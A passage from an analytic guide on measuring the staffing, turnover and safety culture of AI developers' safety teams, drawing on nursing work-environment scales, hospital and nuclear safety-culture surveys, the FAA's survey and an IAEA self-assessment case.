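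OpenAI also disbanded its six- or seven-person Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and moved its members to other teams. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist. He left in July, according to an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). A count that ended in March would have recorded him as a transfer. An assessor should follow every member of a dissolved team for at least a year and note who still works mainly on safety.

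Suppose the invented developer starts the year with 60 safety staff, loses 18 and hires 12. Headcount falls by only 10%, to 54. Of the 18 who left, nine resigned, one was dismissed and eight transferred to product teams. As a share of the average headcount of 57, the resignation rate is 16% and the total exit rate is 32%.

To interpret the 16%, the assessor needs the rate for other technical staff at the same company. If 12% of them resigned, the safety team lost about two more people than expected. At that rate, chance alone would produce nine or more resignations about one time in four, so the difference is weak evidence of a problem. The eight transfers may be more worrying, and the assessor should ask whether those people chose to move. The assessor should also compare people of similar seniority and length of service, since staff often wait to resign until they have earned a block of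 shares.

Without such a comparison, ordinary turnover can look like a protest. Mint's *Who is David Robinson* lists ten other senior people who left OpenAI in 2026, seven of whom held posts outside safety and ethics, including the chief operating officer and the chief marketing officer.

### Why public resignations mislead

Newspapers report on the staff who speak publicly about leaving, who are a small and unusual group. *One exit after another* (Tech Brew, 2026) reports that at least four senior people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026, for varied reasons. Four departures are too few to calculate a turnover rate, and the reasons may not concern working conditions. Steven Adler, who announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, called the global race towards artificial general intelligence a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher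 quits*). Someone could hold that view even with a reasonable workload and an excellent manager.

Money affects who speaks. 凤凰网 reports that some readers of Robinson's essay demanded that people who resign on grounds of conscience disclose how much equity they hold and how much they have sold. That is a fair question about motive, but it doesn't refute anything Robinson wrote. It also suggests that the public record leaves out staff who can't afford to speak. A junior tester with the same complaint and mostly unvested shares has good reason to stay, or to leave quietly. Confidentiality terms can also silence people who want to explain themselves, as Sharma's case shows.

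When someone leaves for a job at a rival, outsiders can also mistake the move for a protest. Goldman counted John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, among the safety departures of 2024. Schulman had moved to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, and said publicly that a lack of support for that research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. He may have been tactful, but an assessor can't assume so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has explained the departures of safety researchers by saying that his "vibes don't really fit" with traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. A count of departures doesn't show whether people left because of a mismatch of outlook, a better offer or a shortage of compute.

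Departures can also cause further departures. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in late 2024, cited a change in the company's culture after important colleagues had gone. Five resignations after a respected leader leaves may therefore have one cause, so the assessor should look at the order of departures as well as their number.

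### Exit and stay interviews

Departing employees tend to be polite in exit interviews, because they want a reference and may work with the same people again. In a 1985 study by Zarandona and Camuso, 38% of leavers blamed pay and benefits in the exit interview and 4% blamed their supervisors. When they were asked again 18 months later, 12% blamed pay and 24% blamed their supervisors. An AI developer should therefore have an outside firm repeat the interview after six months or a year, and should promise in writing that no confidentiality or non-disparagement term applies to the answers.

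Exit interview questions should be specific enough that the answers can be checked. An assessor can compare the answer to "Which tests did you not finish before your last launch?" with the testing records, whereas "Were you happy with the culture?" invites a vague reply. People who transferred from safety to product teams need the same interview, but most companies forget them because they haven't left the company.

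In stay interviews, companies ask current staff similar questions, while there is still time to act on the answers. Someone outside the team's reporting line asks each person what keeps them in the job, when they last thought about leaving, and what had happened just before. If six of ten testers mention the same launch, management can run the next one differently.

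## The nursing survey of work environments and the hospital standard that grew from the same research

Stay interviews explain why particular people remain, but they don't produce a score that an assessor can compare between teams or years. Nursing researchers also began by asking why people stay, and their work led to a survey that produces such a score. During the American nurse shortage of the early 1980s, some hospitals kept their nurses while others could not fill their posts. The American Academy of Nursing identified 41 hospitals that had kept their nurses, and in 1983 McClure, Poulin, Sovie and Wandelt reported on what these "magnet hospitals" had in common. Nurses there had respected leaders, enough colleagues, good relations with physicians and a say in decisions.

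Kramer and Hafner turned these findings into a 65-item questionnaire, the Nursing Work Index. Lake's *Development of the practice environment scale of the Nursing Work Index* (2002) derived a shorter survey with five subscales, the Practice Environment Scale, from answers that nurses in 16 magnet hospitals gave in 1985 and 1986. Lake checked the subscales against answers from 11,636 nurses in Pennsylvania.

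The 1983 study examined only hospitals that kept their nurses, so, like any study limited to successful organisations, it could not show whether the others lacked the same features. Lake compared magnet hospitals with other hospitals and found higher scores in the magnet group. This is some evidence that the scale works, but its items came from descriptions of magnet hospitals, so high scores there were to be expected.

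### Statements and scoring

The scale has 31 statements, which Press Ganey's *2018 NDNQI RN Survey with Practice Environment Scale* (2018) lists in full. Each describes a feature of the workplace, such as a chief nursing officer with as much power as other top executives, supervisors who use mistakes as a chance to learn, or enough staff to get the work done. Nurses say whether the feature is present in their current job by choosing "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". Agency nurses may not answer, and other nurses may answer only if they spend at least half their time on direct patient care and have worked on the ward for three months.

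Answers range from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). A nurse who answers 2, 1, 2 and 3 to the four statements about staffing has a staffing score of 2.0, the average of the four. All 31 statements describe something good, which makes scoring easy, but someone who ticks "agree" for every statement without reading them gets a good score.

The way an assessor combines individual scores can change the result. If 20 nurses on one ward average 3.0 for staffing and 5 nurses on another average 1.8, the average over all 25 nurses is 2.76, but the average of the two ward scores is 2.4. The first method gives each nurse equal weight, so it can hide a small ward's low score. It could also hide low scores from a testing team of five in a safety department of 60.

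Ward scores are less stable, however, because they rest on few answers. *Measure Submission and Evaluation Worksheet 5.0* (2012), from the National Quality Forum, a US non-profit that endorsed health care measures, sets a minimum of 15 completed surveys per hospital, or 30 if the hospital publishes the result. The invented developer's 60 safety staff would return 36 surveys at the typical response rate of 60%, but its 12 testers could not reach 15 even if they all answered.

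A hospital's overall score, the composite, is the mean of its five subscale means. Under the usual classification, a hospital is favourable if at least four subscale means exceed 2.5, mixed if two or three do, and unfavourable if one or none does. The table applies this to an invented hospital and compares it with 47 real ones in a pilot that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, ran in 2007 and 2008.

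| Subscale | Statements | Invented hospital | Median of 47 hospitals | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation in hospital affairs | 9 | 2.9 | 2.74 | 2.33–3.09 |
| Foundations for quality of care | 10 | 2.7 | 2.96 | 2.67–3.28 |
| Managers' ability and support | 5 | 2.6 | 2.90 | 2.42–3.19 |
| Adequacy of staffing and resources | 4 | 2.1 | 2.66 | 2.30–3.05 |
| Relations between nurses and physicians | 3 | 3.0 | 2.97 | 2.69–3.30 |
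| Composite | 31 | 2.66 | 2.85 | 2.57–3.14 |

The invented hospital counts as favourable because four of its means exceed 2.5, yet its staffing score is lower than that of any hospital in the pilot. Another hospital with means of 3.4, 3.3, 3.2, 2.5 and 2.5 would count only as mixed, although its composite is 2.98. Anyone who publishes the category should therefore publish the five subscale scores with it.

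The threshold of 2.5 is the midpoint of the scale, where agreement starts to outweigh disagreement. It does not indicate how many nurses a ward needs. It was also easy to pass. All 47 pilot hospitals exceeded it on foundations and on relations with physicians, so none could be rated unfavourable, and each needed to exceed it on only two of the other three subscales to be rated favourable.

### Reliability and validity

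Researchers usually check such a scale with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a set of statements rise and fall together. A value of 1 means perfect consistency, and 0.7 is a common minimum. Improvement Science Research Network's *Practice Environment Scale* (2024) gives values from 0.71 to 0.84 for Lake's original scale.

Later results are more mixed. The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet* summarises a 2019 review by Zangaro and Jones of 51 studies, in which average reliability was 0.946 but values for single subscales ranged from 0.56 to 0.93. Questionnaires with many items tend to have a high alpha, so the subscale values are a better test. The lowest value was for the subscale on foundations for quality of care, which combines staff training, colleagues' competence and written care plans in one score.

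The five subscales may not be the best grouping either. Lake and McHugh analysed answers from nearly 19,000 nurses in three states and preferred four groups. An assessor can still use the five as convenient headings, but should look at the answers to individual statements before deciding what to change.

Alpha can't show whether nurses describe their hospital correctly. Comparing their scores with other facts gives better evidence. Many studies have found less burnout and less intention to leave where scores are higher, and several have found fewer patient deaths. The National Quality Forum acknowledges that in much of this research the same nurses supplied both the score and the outcome, because such data are easier to collect. A nurse who dislikes her job may rate everything lower, which would link scores to outcomes even if the environment had no effect.

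### Shorter versions

Busy staff may not finish a 31-item survey, so Lake and colleagues' *Validation of a short form of the practice environment scale* (2024) cut the scale to five items, choosing from each subscale the one that best predicted the rest. *The Role of Surveillance in the Association Between the Nurse Work Environment* lists the five items, which cover whether the administration listens and responds, whether physicians and nurses work well together, whether the nurse manager is a good leader, whether there are enough staff, and whether a clear philosophy of nursing guides care.

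In data from 760 hospitals, the short form's composite score correlated at 0.94 with that of a 28-item version. The two forms put 88% of hospitals in the same category, so the choice of form would have changed the category of about one hospital in eight. The short form has since been endorsed as a US national quality measure, according to University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Penn Nursing's Practice Environment Scale*.

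A safety team could answer the five-question short form every quarter and the full survey once a year. But one question per subscale can't show why a score is low. A low staffing score could mean that the team has too few testers, or that it has enough but they spend their days repairing software. The short form also doesn't ask whether the head of the profession has as much power as other executives, a question that is especially important when assessing a safety team.

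### Criticisms and replies

Many of the statements are more than forty years old. *Modernizing Measure of the Nurse Work Environment* (2023) points out that nobody had significantly re-evaluated them since the 1980s. The researchers gave an updated version to 818 US hospital nurses and found it adequately reliable and valid, but said it needed more testing. Keeping the old wording lets hospitals compare new scores with twenty years of earlier ones. An AI developer has no earlier scores to compare with, so it can rewrite any statements that don't fit.

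Another possible problem is a ceiling effect, in which so many respondents give the top answer that the survey can't distinguish good workplaces from excellent ones. Hospital averages show little sign of this, since the composite ranged from 2.48 to 3.17 across 22 studies, well below the maximum of 4. But the range is narrow, so a difference of 0.1 may look trivial and still move a hospital past many others. A member of the committee that reviewed the scale for the National Quality Forum could not tell how large a difference had to be to matter.

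Another member suspected that unhappy nurses would be less likely to answer, which would make hospitals look better than they are. The developers' submission already included some evidence against this, a follow-up survey of nurses who had not responded at first, whose answers had the same mean and spread. That is reassuring about nurses in general, but less so about a workplace that has just dismissed critics, where staff may not answer because they are afraid. The committee did not reach consensus at its first meeting in 2022, but endorsed the scale after the National Quality Forum (2022) arranged a second vote.

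Cultural fit is a more serious limit. By 2012 researchers had translated the scale into 23 languages or variants, and the National Quality Forum took the consistent results as support for using it internationally. But *Nursing Practice Environment, Work‐Family Conflict, and Turnover Intention Among Female Nurses* reports that the validation study of the Japanese version found only partial support for its grouping of statements. A Dutch version described in *Enhancing work environments and reducing turnover intention* has seven statements about relations with physicians, while Lake's has three, and the Dutch version's lowest subscale alpha is 0.56. A Dutch score for relations therefore doesn't measure quite the same thing as an American one. An assessor who compared safety teams in San Francisco and Beijing would have the same problem, even with a careful translation.

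### The Magnet Recognition Program

In the early 1990s the American Nurses Credentialing Center, a subsidiary of the American Nurses Association, turned the idea of the magnet hospital into a formal award. To apply for Magnet recognition, a hospital must have a chief nursing officer with a graduate degree and submit written evidence about its nursing leadership, nurses' part in running the hospital, the quality of their practice, their research and improvements, and measured results. Appraisers then visit and talk to nurses on the wards to check whether the documents describe the hospital accurately. Recognition lasts four years, after which the hospital has to apply again.

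The hospital must show that most of its units outperform national benchmarks for nurses' satisfaction, patients' satisfaction, and clinical measures such as falls. The Practice Environment Scale is one of the surveys hospitals use to measure nurses' satisfaction. In 2018 Press Ganey charged $1,300 extra for a version with added questions to cover all seven of Magnet's survey domains.

Under the program's 2019 manual, a hospital could choose which four of the seven domains to present. Staffing and resources was one of the seven, so a hospital with poor staffing scores could leave that domain out. A similar standard for AI developers should make the staffing domain compulsory, since companies will present their best results.

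The survey fee is a tiny part of the cost of a first recognition. A commonly cited average for the total, including fees, staff time and improvements, is about $2.1 million over a little more than four years. That is a lot for a small hospital but very little for a leading AI developer, since it is about half a year's combined base pay for the twelve OpenAI testers in the earlier salary example.

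Critics say that Magnet rewards hospitals that were already good, or at least could afford to apply. Friese and colleagues strongly supported this criticism in 2015, when they found that surgical patients did better in Magnet hospitals but that results did not improve after hospitals gained recognition. In the same year, Kutney-Lee and colleagues found that 11 Pennsylvania hospitals that became Magnets between 1999 and 2007 had improved their work environments much more than 125 hospitals that did not become Magnets.

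The two findings are compatible if hospitals make most of their improvements while preparing to apply. Hospitals that were already improving may also be more likely to apply, and a sample of 11 is too small to rule that out. So a Magnet award is decent evidence that a hospital is a good place for nurses to work, but much weaker evidence that the program made it one. An AI standard could be more informative if applicants had to publish their survey scores both when they enrolled and when they passed, and if the awarding body also published the scores of companies that failed or withdrew.

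### Adapting the scale to an AI safety team

The table covers all 31 statements, paraphrased, with some similar ones on the same line.

| Subscale | For nurses | For safety staff | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Career ladder; chances of advancement | Safety staff can reach the top technical grades without joining a product team | Close |
| Participation | Nurses can take part in policy decisions | Testers help write the rules for releasing a model | Close |
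| Participation | Chief nursing officer is visible and accessible | Testers can easily reach the head of safety | Close |
| Participation | Chief nursing officer has as much power as other top executives | Head of safety has as much power as the heads of research and product | Close |
| Participation | Administration listens and responds to concerns | Executives listen and respond to safety staff's concerns | Close |
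| Participation | Nurses share in governance; can serve on committees | Testers share in decisions on releases; can sit on the reviewing body | Close |
| Participation | Nursing administrators consult staff on daily problems | Safety managers consult testers on daily problems | Close |
| Foundations | Continuing education | Paid time to learn new testing methods | Close |
| Foundations | Experienced nurses guide new ones | Experienced testers guide new ones | Close |
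| Foundations | Colleagues are competent | Same | Close |
| Foundations | Administration expects high standards | Executives expect thorough tests even close to a launch | Close |
| Foundations | Active quality assurance | Someone repeats a sample of finished tests | Close |
| Foundations | Current written care plan for every patient | Current written test plan for every model | Close |
| Foundations | Same nurse looks after a patient from day to day | Same tester follows a model from training to release | Loose |
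| Foundations | Clear philosophy of nursing | Shared view of what makes a test adequate | Loose |
| Foundations | Care follows a nursing model, not a medical one; nurses use nursing diagnoses | No counterpart | None |
| Managers | Supportive supervisors; a good manager and leader; praise for good work | Same | Close |
| Managers | Supervisors treat mistakes as a chance to learn | Managers treat a missed danger as a chance to learn | Close |
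| Managers | Manager backs nurses in a conflict with a physician | Manager backs testers in a conflict with a product lead | Close |
| Staffing | Support services leave time for patients | Engineers maintain the testing tools, leaving testers time to test | Close |
| Staffing | Time to discuss patients' problems with other nurses | Time to discuss odd results with other testers | Close |
| Staffing | Enough nurses for good care | Enough testers to test each danger properly | Close |
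| Staffing | Enough staff to get the work done | Same | Close |
| Relations | Good working relations, teamwork and joint practice with physicians | The same three with the engineers who build the models | Close |

The statements about staffing need the fewest changes, but they omit computing power, so the survey should add one such as "I get the compute my tests need in time to use it". Testers may also be worse judges of staffing than nurses, because a nurse on a short-staffed ward can see which patients waited, while a tester who skips a test may never learn what it would have found. After a few launches, she may think of the shortened list as the whole job. If the 12 testers in the invented example agreed that they had enough staff, but could cover only 70% of the tests according to the workload calculation, the assessor should rely on the calculation.

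Participation also carries over well, and an assessor can check several of the answers against records. If staff say the head of safety has as much power as the head of product, but the pay records and decision log show otherwise, staff may not know how releases are decided. A low score despite strong written powers would suggest that staff have never seen anyone use those powers.

Safety staff, like nurses, work with a more powerful group, but that group's power has a different source. Physicians have separate training and a separate licence, whereas engineers often have the same degrees and job titles as the safety researchers who test their models. The engineers have more power because the company earns money when their models launch. Physicians and nurses also want the same patient to recover, but a product lead may want a launch that a tester wants to delay. A high score for relations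 between the two groups could therefore mean that they settle disagreements well or that the testers have stopped disagreeing. The assessor can tell which by comparing the score with the number of delays the team recommended.

Hospital benchmarks don't apply to AI developers. A staffing score of 2.66 was typical of the pilot hospitals, but nobody knows what score is typical of AI developers, and nobody has yet tested the adapted statements on safety staff. Comparisons within the company are more useful for now, as with the British questionnaire on working conditions, though other technical staff can answer only the statements that apply to them.

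The scale has a larger gap on staff voice. Its items cover whether the administration responds to concerns, but not whether a nurse can raise one without being punished. When the National Quality Forum's committee objected that the scale didn't mention workplace culture, the scale's developers agreed that culture mattered and pointed to separate surveys on patient safety culture.

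## Surveys of safety culture in hospitals, nuclear plants and aviation

The best-known patient safety survey comes from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US health department. It is one of several surveys that ask staff what happens to safety when it competes with speed, cost or output. An organisation's safety culture is the shared values and habits that decide such conflicts. Its safety climate is what staff say in a survey about how safety fares at a given time. Researchers disagree about whether a questionnaire can measure the culture or only the climate.

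### The hospital survey

AHRQ's web page *SOPS Hospital Survey* encourages hospitals to use version 2.0 of the survey, released in 2019, rather than the original. AHRQ staff explained in a webcast that users had asked for a "don't know" answer and for statements that fit a "just culture", in which an organisation learns from honest mistakes instead of punishing them. The new version has 32 statements in ten groups. It also asks respondents how many safety events they have reported in the past year and how they rate patient safety overall.

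Three of the ten groups are especially relevant to an AI safety team. Staffing and work pace covers whether there are enough people, whether they work too long, and whether the unit relies too much on temporary staff or works at a dangerously rushed pace. Communication openness covers whether staff speak up, even to people with more authority, and whether those people listen. Response to error covers whether the unit learns from mistakes or blames whoever made them. The other groups are teamwork, organisational learning, supervisor support, management support, communication about errors, reporting of events, and handovers.

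AHRQ reports results as percent positive, the share of answers to a statement that are favourable. For most statements, that means "agree" or "strongly agree". But one statement about staffing reads "Staff in this unit work longer hours than is best for patient care", so there the favourable answers are "disagree" and "strongly disagree". Suppose 22 people answer it:

| Answer | People | Counts as positive? |
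|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 2 | Yes |
| Disagree | 4 | Yes |
| Neither | 4 | No |
| Agree | 7 | No |
| Strongly agree | 3 | No |
| Don't know | 2 | Left out |

Six of the 20 usable answers are favourable, so the score is 30%. An analyst who forgot to reverse the statement, or reversed it twice, would report 50%. AHRQ tells hospitals to submit answers to its database unreversed. If the other three statements about staffing score 55%, 60% and 35%, the group's score is the average of all four, 45%.

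Percent positive is easy to explain to a board, but it doesn't distinguish neutral answers from unfavourable ones. A unit with 30% favourable and 70% neutral answers gets the same score as one with 30% favourable and 70% strongly unfavourable answers, although the second has a much more serious problem.

In the final pilot, 4,345 staff in 25 hospitals answered the survey, and nine of the ten groups of statements reached the usual minimum alpha of 0.7. The group on staffing and work pace narrowly missed it, at 0.67, which is a reason to read its four answers separately. The lower alpha isn't surprising, since a ward can have enough staff and still depend on temporary ones.

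The pilot covered less than 1% of US hospitals, and AHRQ did not choose them by statistical sampling. The comparative database is much larger, with about 400 hospitals in 2022, but those hospitals volunteered. Teamwork had the highest average score that year, at about 80%, and staffing and work pace had the lowest, at about 50%. A hospital that scores 50% on staffing is therefore typical, but it may still have too few staff.

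AHRQ accepts data only from hospitals that ran the whole survey without significant changes. An AI developer could not submit its data because it would have to replace the word "patient" throughout the survey.

### The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire

Bryan Sexton and colleagues published the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire in 2006, adapting it from a survey of airline cockpit crews. The full version has 60 questions and the common short form has 36. Its six scales cover teamwork, safety climate, job satisfaction, perceptions of management, working conditions and stress recognition. The stress recognition scale measures whether people accept that fatigue and heavy workloads make their own work worse. An overworked testing team may be more dangerous if its members deny this than if they complain about it.

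Staff answer from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). For each scale, the analyst averages each person's answers and converts the average to a score from 0 to 100, so an average of 4 ("agree slightly") becomes 75. The usual summary is the percentage of people who score 75 or more, unlike AHRQ's percent positive, which is a percentage of answers.

The two methods can give very different results from the same answers. Suppose every tester in a team agrees slightly with three of four statements and is neutral on the fourth. By AHRQ's method, the team is 75% positive. By the other method, the team is 0% positive, because each tester's average of 3.75 converts to 69, which is below the cutoff. A company that quotes a percent-positive score should state which method it used.

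The questionnaire's original benchmarks came from 10,843 staff in 203 clinical areas in the United States, Britain and New Zealand, and are now about twenty years old. Its best-known weakness is the stress recognition scale. Later researchers found that scores on this scale did not rise and fall with scores on the other five, so including it in an overall safety score makes little sense. An assessor can still use it alone to measure awareness of fatigue, which is worth knowing even if it isn't part of safety climate.

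### Edmondson's psychological safety scale

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, published a much shorter questionnaire in 1999, based on a study of 51 teams in a manufacturing company. It measures psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members can admit errors, ask questions and disagree without being punished or humiliated. Its seven statements cover topics such as whether the team holds mistakes against people, whether members can raise difficult problems, and whether it is hard to ask for help.

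Each answer runs from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). Three statements are negative, so the analyst subtracts those answers from 8 before averaging all seven answers. Because the scale measures a shared belief, the analyst should also check that team members agree. If three people in a team of six score 6 and the other three score 2, the average is 4 even though the team has no shared belief.

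The scale has no official benchmark database, so it works best for comparing teams within a company. One of its statements is that it is safe to take a risk in the team. Edmondson meant the risk of looking foolish or annoying colleagues, but a safety tester might well think of releasing a risky model and disagree because the team is careful. The scale also measures little about relations with people outside the team, so testers who trust one another but are afraid of the executives could get an excellent score.

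### The nuclear traits and the freedom to raise concerns

*Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture*, from the US nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, lists ten traits, such as a questioning attitude, careful decision-making and an environment for raising concerns, and divides them into about 40 more specific attributes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises governments on nuclear safety, has a closely related list of ten in its Harmonized Safety Culture Model. World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* reports that the agency wrote the model to suit other kinds of facility as well as power plants.

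Assessors use the traits in both documents as a checklist of subjects to examine, but they have to write or borrow the questions. Neither document gives a score or a benchmark, so two assessors can read the same evidence about, say, "respect" and reach different conclusions.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pays special attention to one part of safety culture, a "safety-conscious work environment", where employees feel free to raise safety concerns with their management and with the NRC without fear of retaliation. An AI developer would not meet this definition if its staff argued freely with their managers but were afraid to contact a regulator.

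The NRC's guidance lists four things to look for: staff who are willing to raise concerns, a normal process that resolves them, another channel for people who don't trust that process, and managers who detect and prevent retaliation. There is no fixed survey or passing score, but the NRC can still act on what it finds. In March 2016 it told the Tennessee Valley Authority in a letter that operators at the Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise concerns. The letter was about a single department, and an average for the whole company could easily have hidden the problem.

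### The Federal Aviation Administration's survey

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, developed its newest safety culture survey for its own staff. It had already surveyed them in late 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022). Congress then required the FAA to assess the safety culture of its aviation safety employees every year until 2031.

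*The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers began with more than 700 statements from existing instruments and sorted them under the IAEA's ten traits. They discarded those that fitted badly, which left about 300. Outside experts then rated how well each statement measured its subject, and the researchers dropped any with an average below 70 out of 100, leaving 146. Finally, FAA staff rated whether their colleagues could understand and answer each statement, which reduced the list to 75.

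Several of the 75 statements would suit an AI developer almost unchanged. They cover whether leaders put safety before production, whether people feel free to stop work when uncertain, and whether deadlines match the effort a task needs. Another covers whether leaders explain decisions that go against professional recommendations, which at an AI developer would include decisions to override the safety team. The main survey has only one statement about resources, but an optional module adds one about staffing and one about pressure to sacrifice safety to finish quickly.

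To keep the survey short, the researchers gave each person two randomly chosen statements per trait, so everyone answered 20 of the 75. They invited 7,734 employees and received 2,879 usable replies, a response rate of 37%. The median respondent took 7.6 minutes.

This method needs a large workforce. Leader responsibility has 12 statements, so about 480 people would have answered each one. The hypothetical AI developer with 60 safety staff might get 36 replies, so six people would answer each of the 12 statements. The FAA's researchers did not report on groups smaller than eight. Everyone on a small team should answer every statement, or the team should use a shorter survey.

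The random selection also prevented the researchers from testing statistically whether the 75 statements really form ten groups. Worthington and colleagues strongly recommend giving everyone all 75 next time. Experts selected the statements carefully, but so far there is little evidence that the trait scores measure ten different things. The report doesn't include the FAA's trait scores, so other organisations have no benchmark.

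Staff doubted that their answers would change anything. Agreement that managers would make meaningful improvements because of the survey averaged 2.67 out of 5, the lowest of the six favourable statements about the survey itself. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers may have counted "don't know" answers as zeros, although they tell users to leave such answers out. Another statement in the same list has an average of 1.09 and a standard deviation of 1.02, a combination that is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5.

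The researchers think the survey could work in other industries with minor revisions, but they warn that small changes in wording can affect answers unpredictably. They also recommend a different answer scale from the one they used, with six options and no neutral one. An AI developer should settle its wording before the first survey and then keep it unchanged.

### Why assessors add other methods

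Questionnaire answers can differ greatly from what happens at work. IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) gives the example of a plant where staff rate themselves 6.7 out of 7 for following procedures, while accident investigations keep finding that people ignored them. Staff may be so confident in their own expertise that they don't see skipping a step as breaking a rule. Watching them work might reveal this, but more survey questions would not.

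Some subjects are also hard to ask about in a survey. In the FAA's survey, for some subjects, such as how the organisation resolves safety problems, more than 20% of answers were neutral, more than 10% were "don't know" or "not applicable", or both. The statements may not have applied to those staff, or the staff may have been reluctant to answer truthfully, and an interviewer can ask them which it was.

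After the 737 MAX crashes, an expert panel commissioned by the FAA examined Boeing's company surveys and thousands of pages of documents, and interviewed more than 250 people. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and engineering employees, and that some staff feared retaliation for reporting safety concerns, according to FLYING's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*.

The other methods also have weaknesses. Documents show what managers intend, but a company may have written them mainly to satisfy a regulator. People behave differently when assessors observe them. Focus groups, which are guided discussions among several employees, show who defers to whom, but junior staff may stay quiet in them. In interviews people can explain themselves, but they are not anonymous. Assessors combine the methods because their weaknesses differ, so a finding that appears in three of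 them is unlikely to come from the weakness of one.

The NRC does the same when it assesses the safety culture of a plant with performance problems. Its assessors hold focus groups, read samples of documents such as investigations of past failures, and have two people make structured observations of selected work. Control-room operators who can't leave their shift may be interviewed alone or in pairs instead of joining a focus group.

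### An assessment from start to finish

The IAEA illustrates its method with a case study of a nuclear site named Plant X. Senior managers first agree what the assessment will cover, set aside time and staff for it, and talk to the unions. They also choose the assessment team. The agency suggests 8 to 12 people from different levels and departments. Plant X's team has two behavioural scientists and members from operations, maintenance, engineering, and health and safety. The agency recommends outside help for a first assessment, because employees find it hard to notice habits they share.

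The team members train in the methods, tell staff that the assessment is not an audit, and then review documents. Plant X has well-written plans for learning from past events and for preventing human error, but no procedures for putting either into practice. Fire doors left open appear repeatedly in reports, and the recorded response is to coach staff and revise the procedure. The team records these facts but does not try to explain them yet.

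The questionnaire includes a statement that staff commonly share operational knowledge. Managers agree with it more than maintenance workers do, and staff under 25 agree least. The analyst records the age difference without explaining it, because older workers may be hoarding information to protect their jobs, or younger staff may not know whom to ask. The response rate is 90% among electricians and 75% among mechanics. A mechanic says his colleagues avoid surveys that other departments use to compare scores.

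A survey can easily lose its anonymity. In this case, the analyst thinks he can guess which manager gave the only strongly negative answer, and opens that person's questionnaire to check that they understood the scale. In an AI safety team of 12, an analyst could probably guess who gave most of the unusual answers.

Focus groups and observation also show senior people interrupting and correcting others in front of colleagues. Interviews suggest that some staff care more about rivalries over status than about the safety of the plant. The team first looks for themes in each method's results separately, so that an early impression from one doesn't influence the others. It then spends three days going through everything again and checking the themes against one another.

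The team first describes the culture, then judges it against the IAEA's standards. From evidence spread across several answers and documents, it concludes that people at Plant X believe expertise and experience are enough to keep the plant safe. They therefore see little value in the formal learning programmes, and junior staff don't get information they need.

The team presents its findings to management in a workshop, and managers then discuss them with the rest of the staff. The people affected help to write the action plan, and someone checks progress 6 to 18 months later. This stage needs particular care, since many attempts to change safety culture fail because they lack evidence-based strategies (Beckel, Yetter and Worthington, 2026, *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions*).

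Plant X is a teaching example, so it shows how the method should work and not how well it works in practice. A full assessment takes a lot of staff time, produces no score, and is typically repeated only every two or three years. The IAEA also warns against using the results as a report card for comparison with others, but an outside rater of AI companies would want to make that comparison.

### Culture or climate

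The theoretical annex to the same guide describes culture as "essentially impossible to measure". It treats culture as layers, with objects and behaviour on the outside, attitudes underneath, and at the centre assumptions so familiar that people no longer notice them. A questionnaire can ask about attitudes, but staff can't report an assumption they don't know they have. At Plant X, for example, nobody would have ticked a box saying that experience makes formal learning unnecessary. Staff may also repeat the company's slogans, so strong agreement that "safety comes first" may show only that they know the slogan.

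Researchers who defend questionnaires reply that shared attitudes are part of culture, and that a survey is the only affordable way to ask thousands of people about them. Daniel Denison, an organisational psychologist, argued in 1996 that research on culture and research on climate differ more in their methods than in what they study. Worthington and colleagues note that a one-time survey usually measures climate, which changes more quickly than culture, but they call their instrument a safety culture survey and advise users to check its results against other evidence.

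The critics are right that a single survey can't separate lasting culture from the current climate. The FAA ran its survey during a reorganisation and changes of leadership, and nobody can tell from one set of answers how much those events affected them. Repeated surveys are better evidence. An AI developer's scores probably reflect something lasting if they hardly change over four years, two chief executives and a dozen launches, but a fall of 20 points after the company dismisses a critic would mean that the survey had measured climate.

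But an assessor often needs to know about the climate. A board deciding on a release next month needs to know whether testers feel able to object now. It can find out with a short survey and a few interviews, and leave the deeper assumptions to a full assessment. The IAEA itself includes questionnaires among its five methods and recommends them for tracking changes over time.

### Choosing an instrument

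| Question an AI developer might ask | Instrument | Length | What to compare the results with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do staffing and pace leave enough time for careful work? | AHRQ hospital survey, staffing and work pace | 4 of 32 statements | The team's earlier scores |
| Do tired testers realise that their work gets worse? | Safety Attitudes Questionnaire, stress recognition | One of 6 scales in a 36-question form | Other technical staff |
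| Can members of a testing team admit mistakes and ask for help? | Edmondson's scale | 7 statements | Other teams in the company |
| Would staff take a concern to a manager or a regulator without fear? | NRC's safety-conscious work environment | Four elements, no fixed survey | Records of concerns and what happened to the people who raised them |
| Which aspects of safety culture has the company never examined? | Nuclear traits | 10 traits | The written description of each trait |
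| Do leaders put safety before deadlines and explain their overrides? | FAA survey | 75 statements, or 20 per person in a large workforce | The decision log, and answers from other departments |
| Why does the same problem keep coming back? | IAEA self-assessment | Five methods | Findings from each of the other methods |

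## Evidence from hospitals on staffing, work environment and deaths

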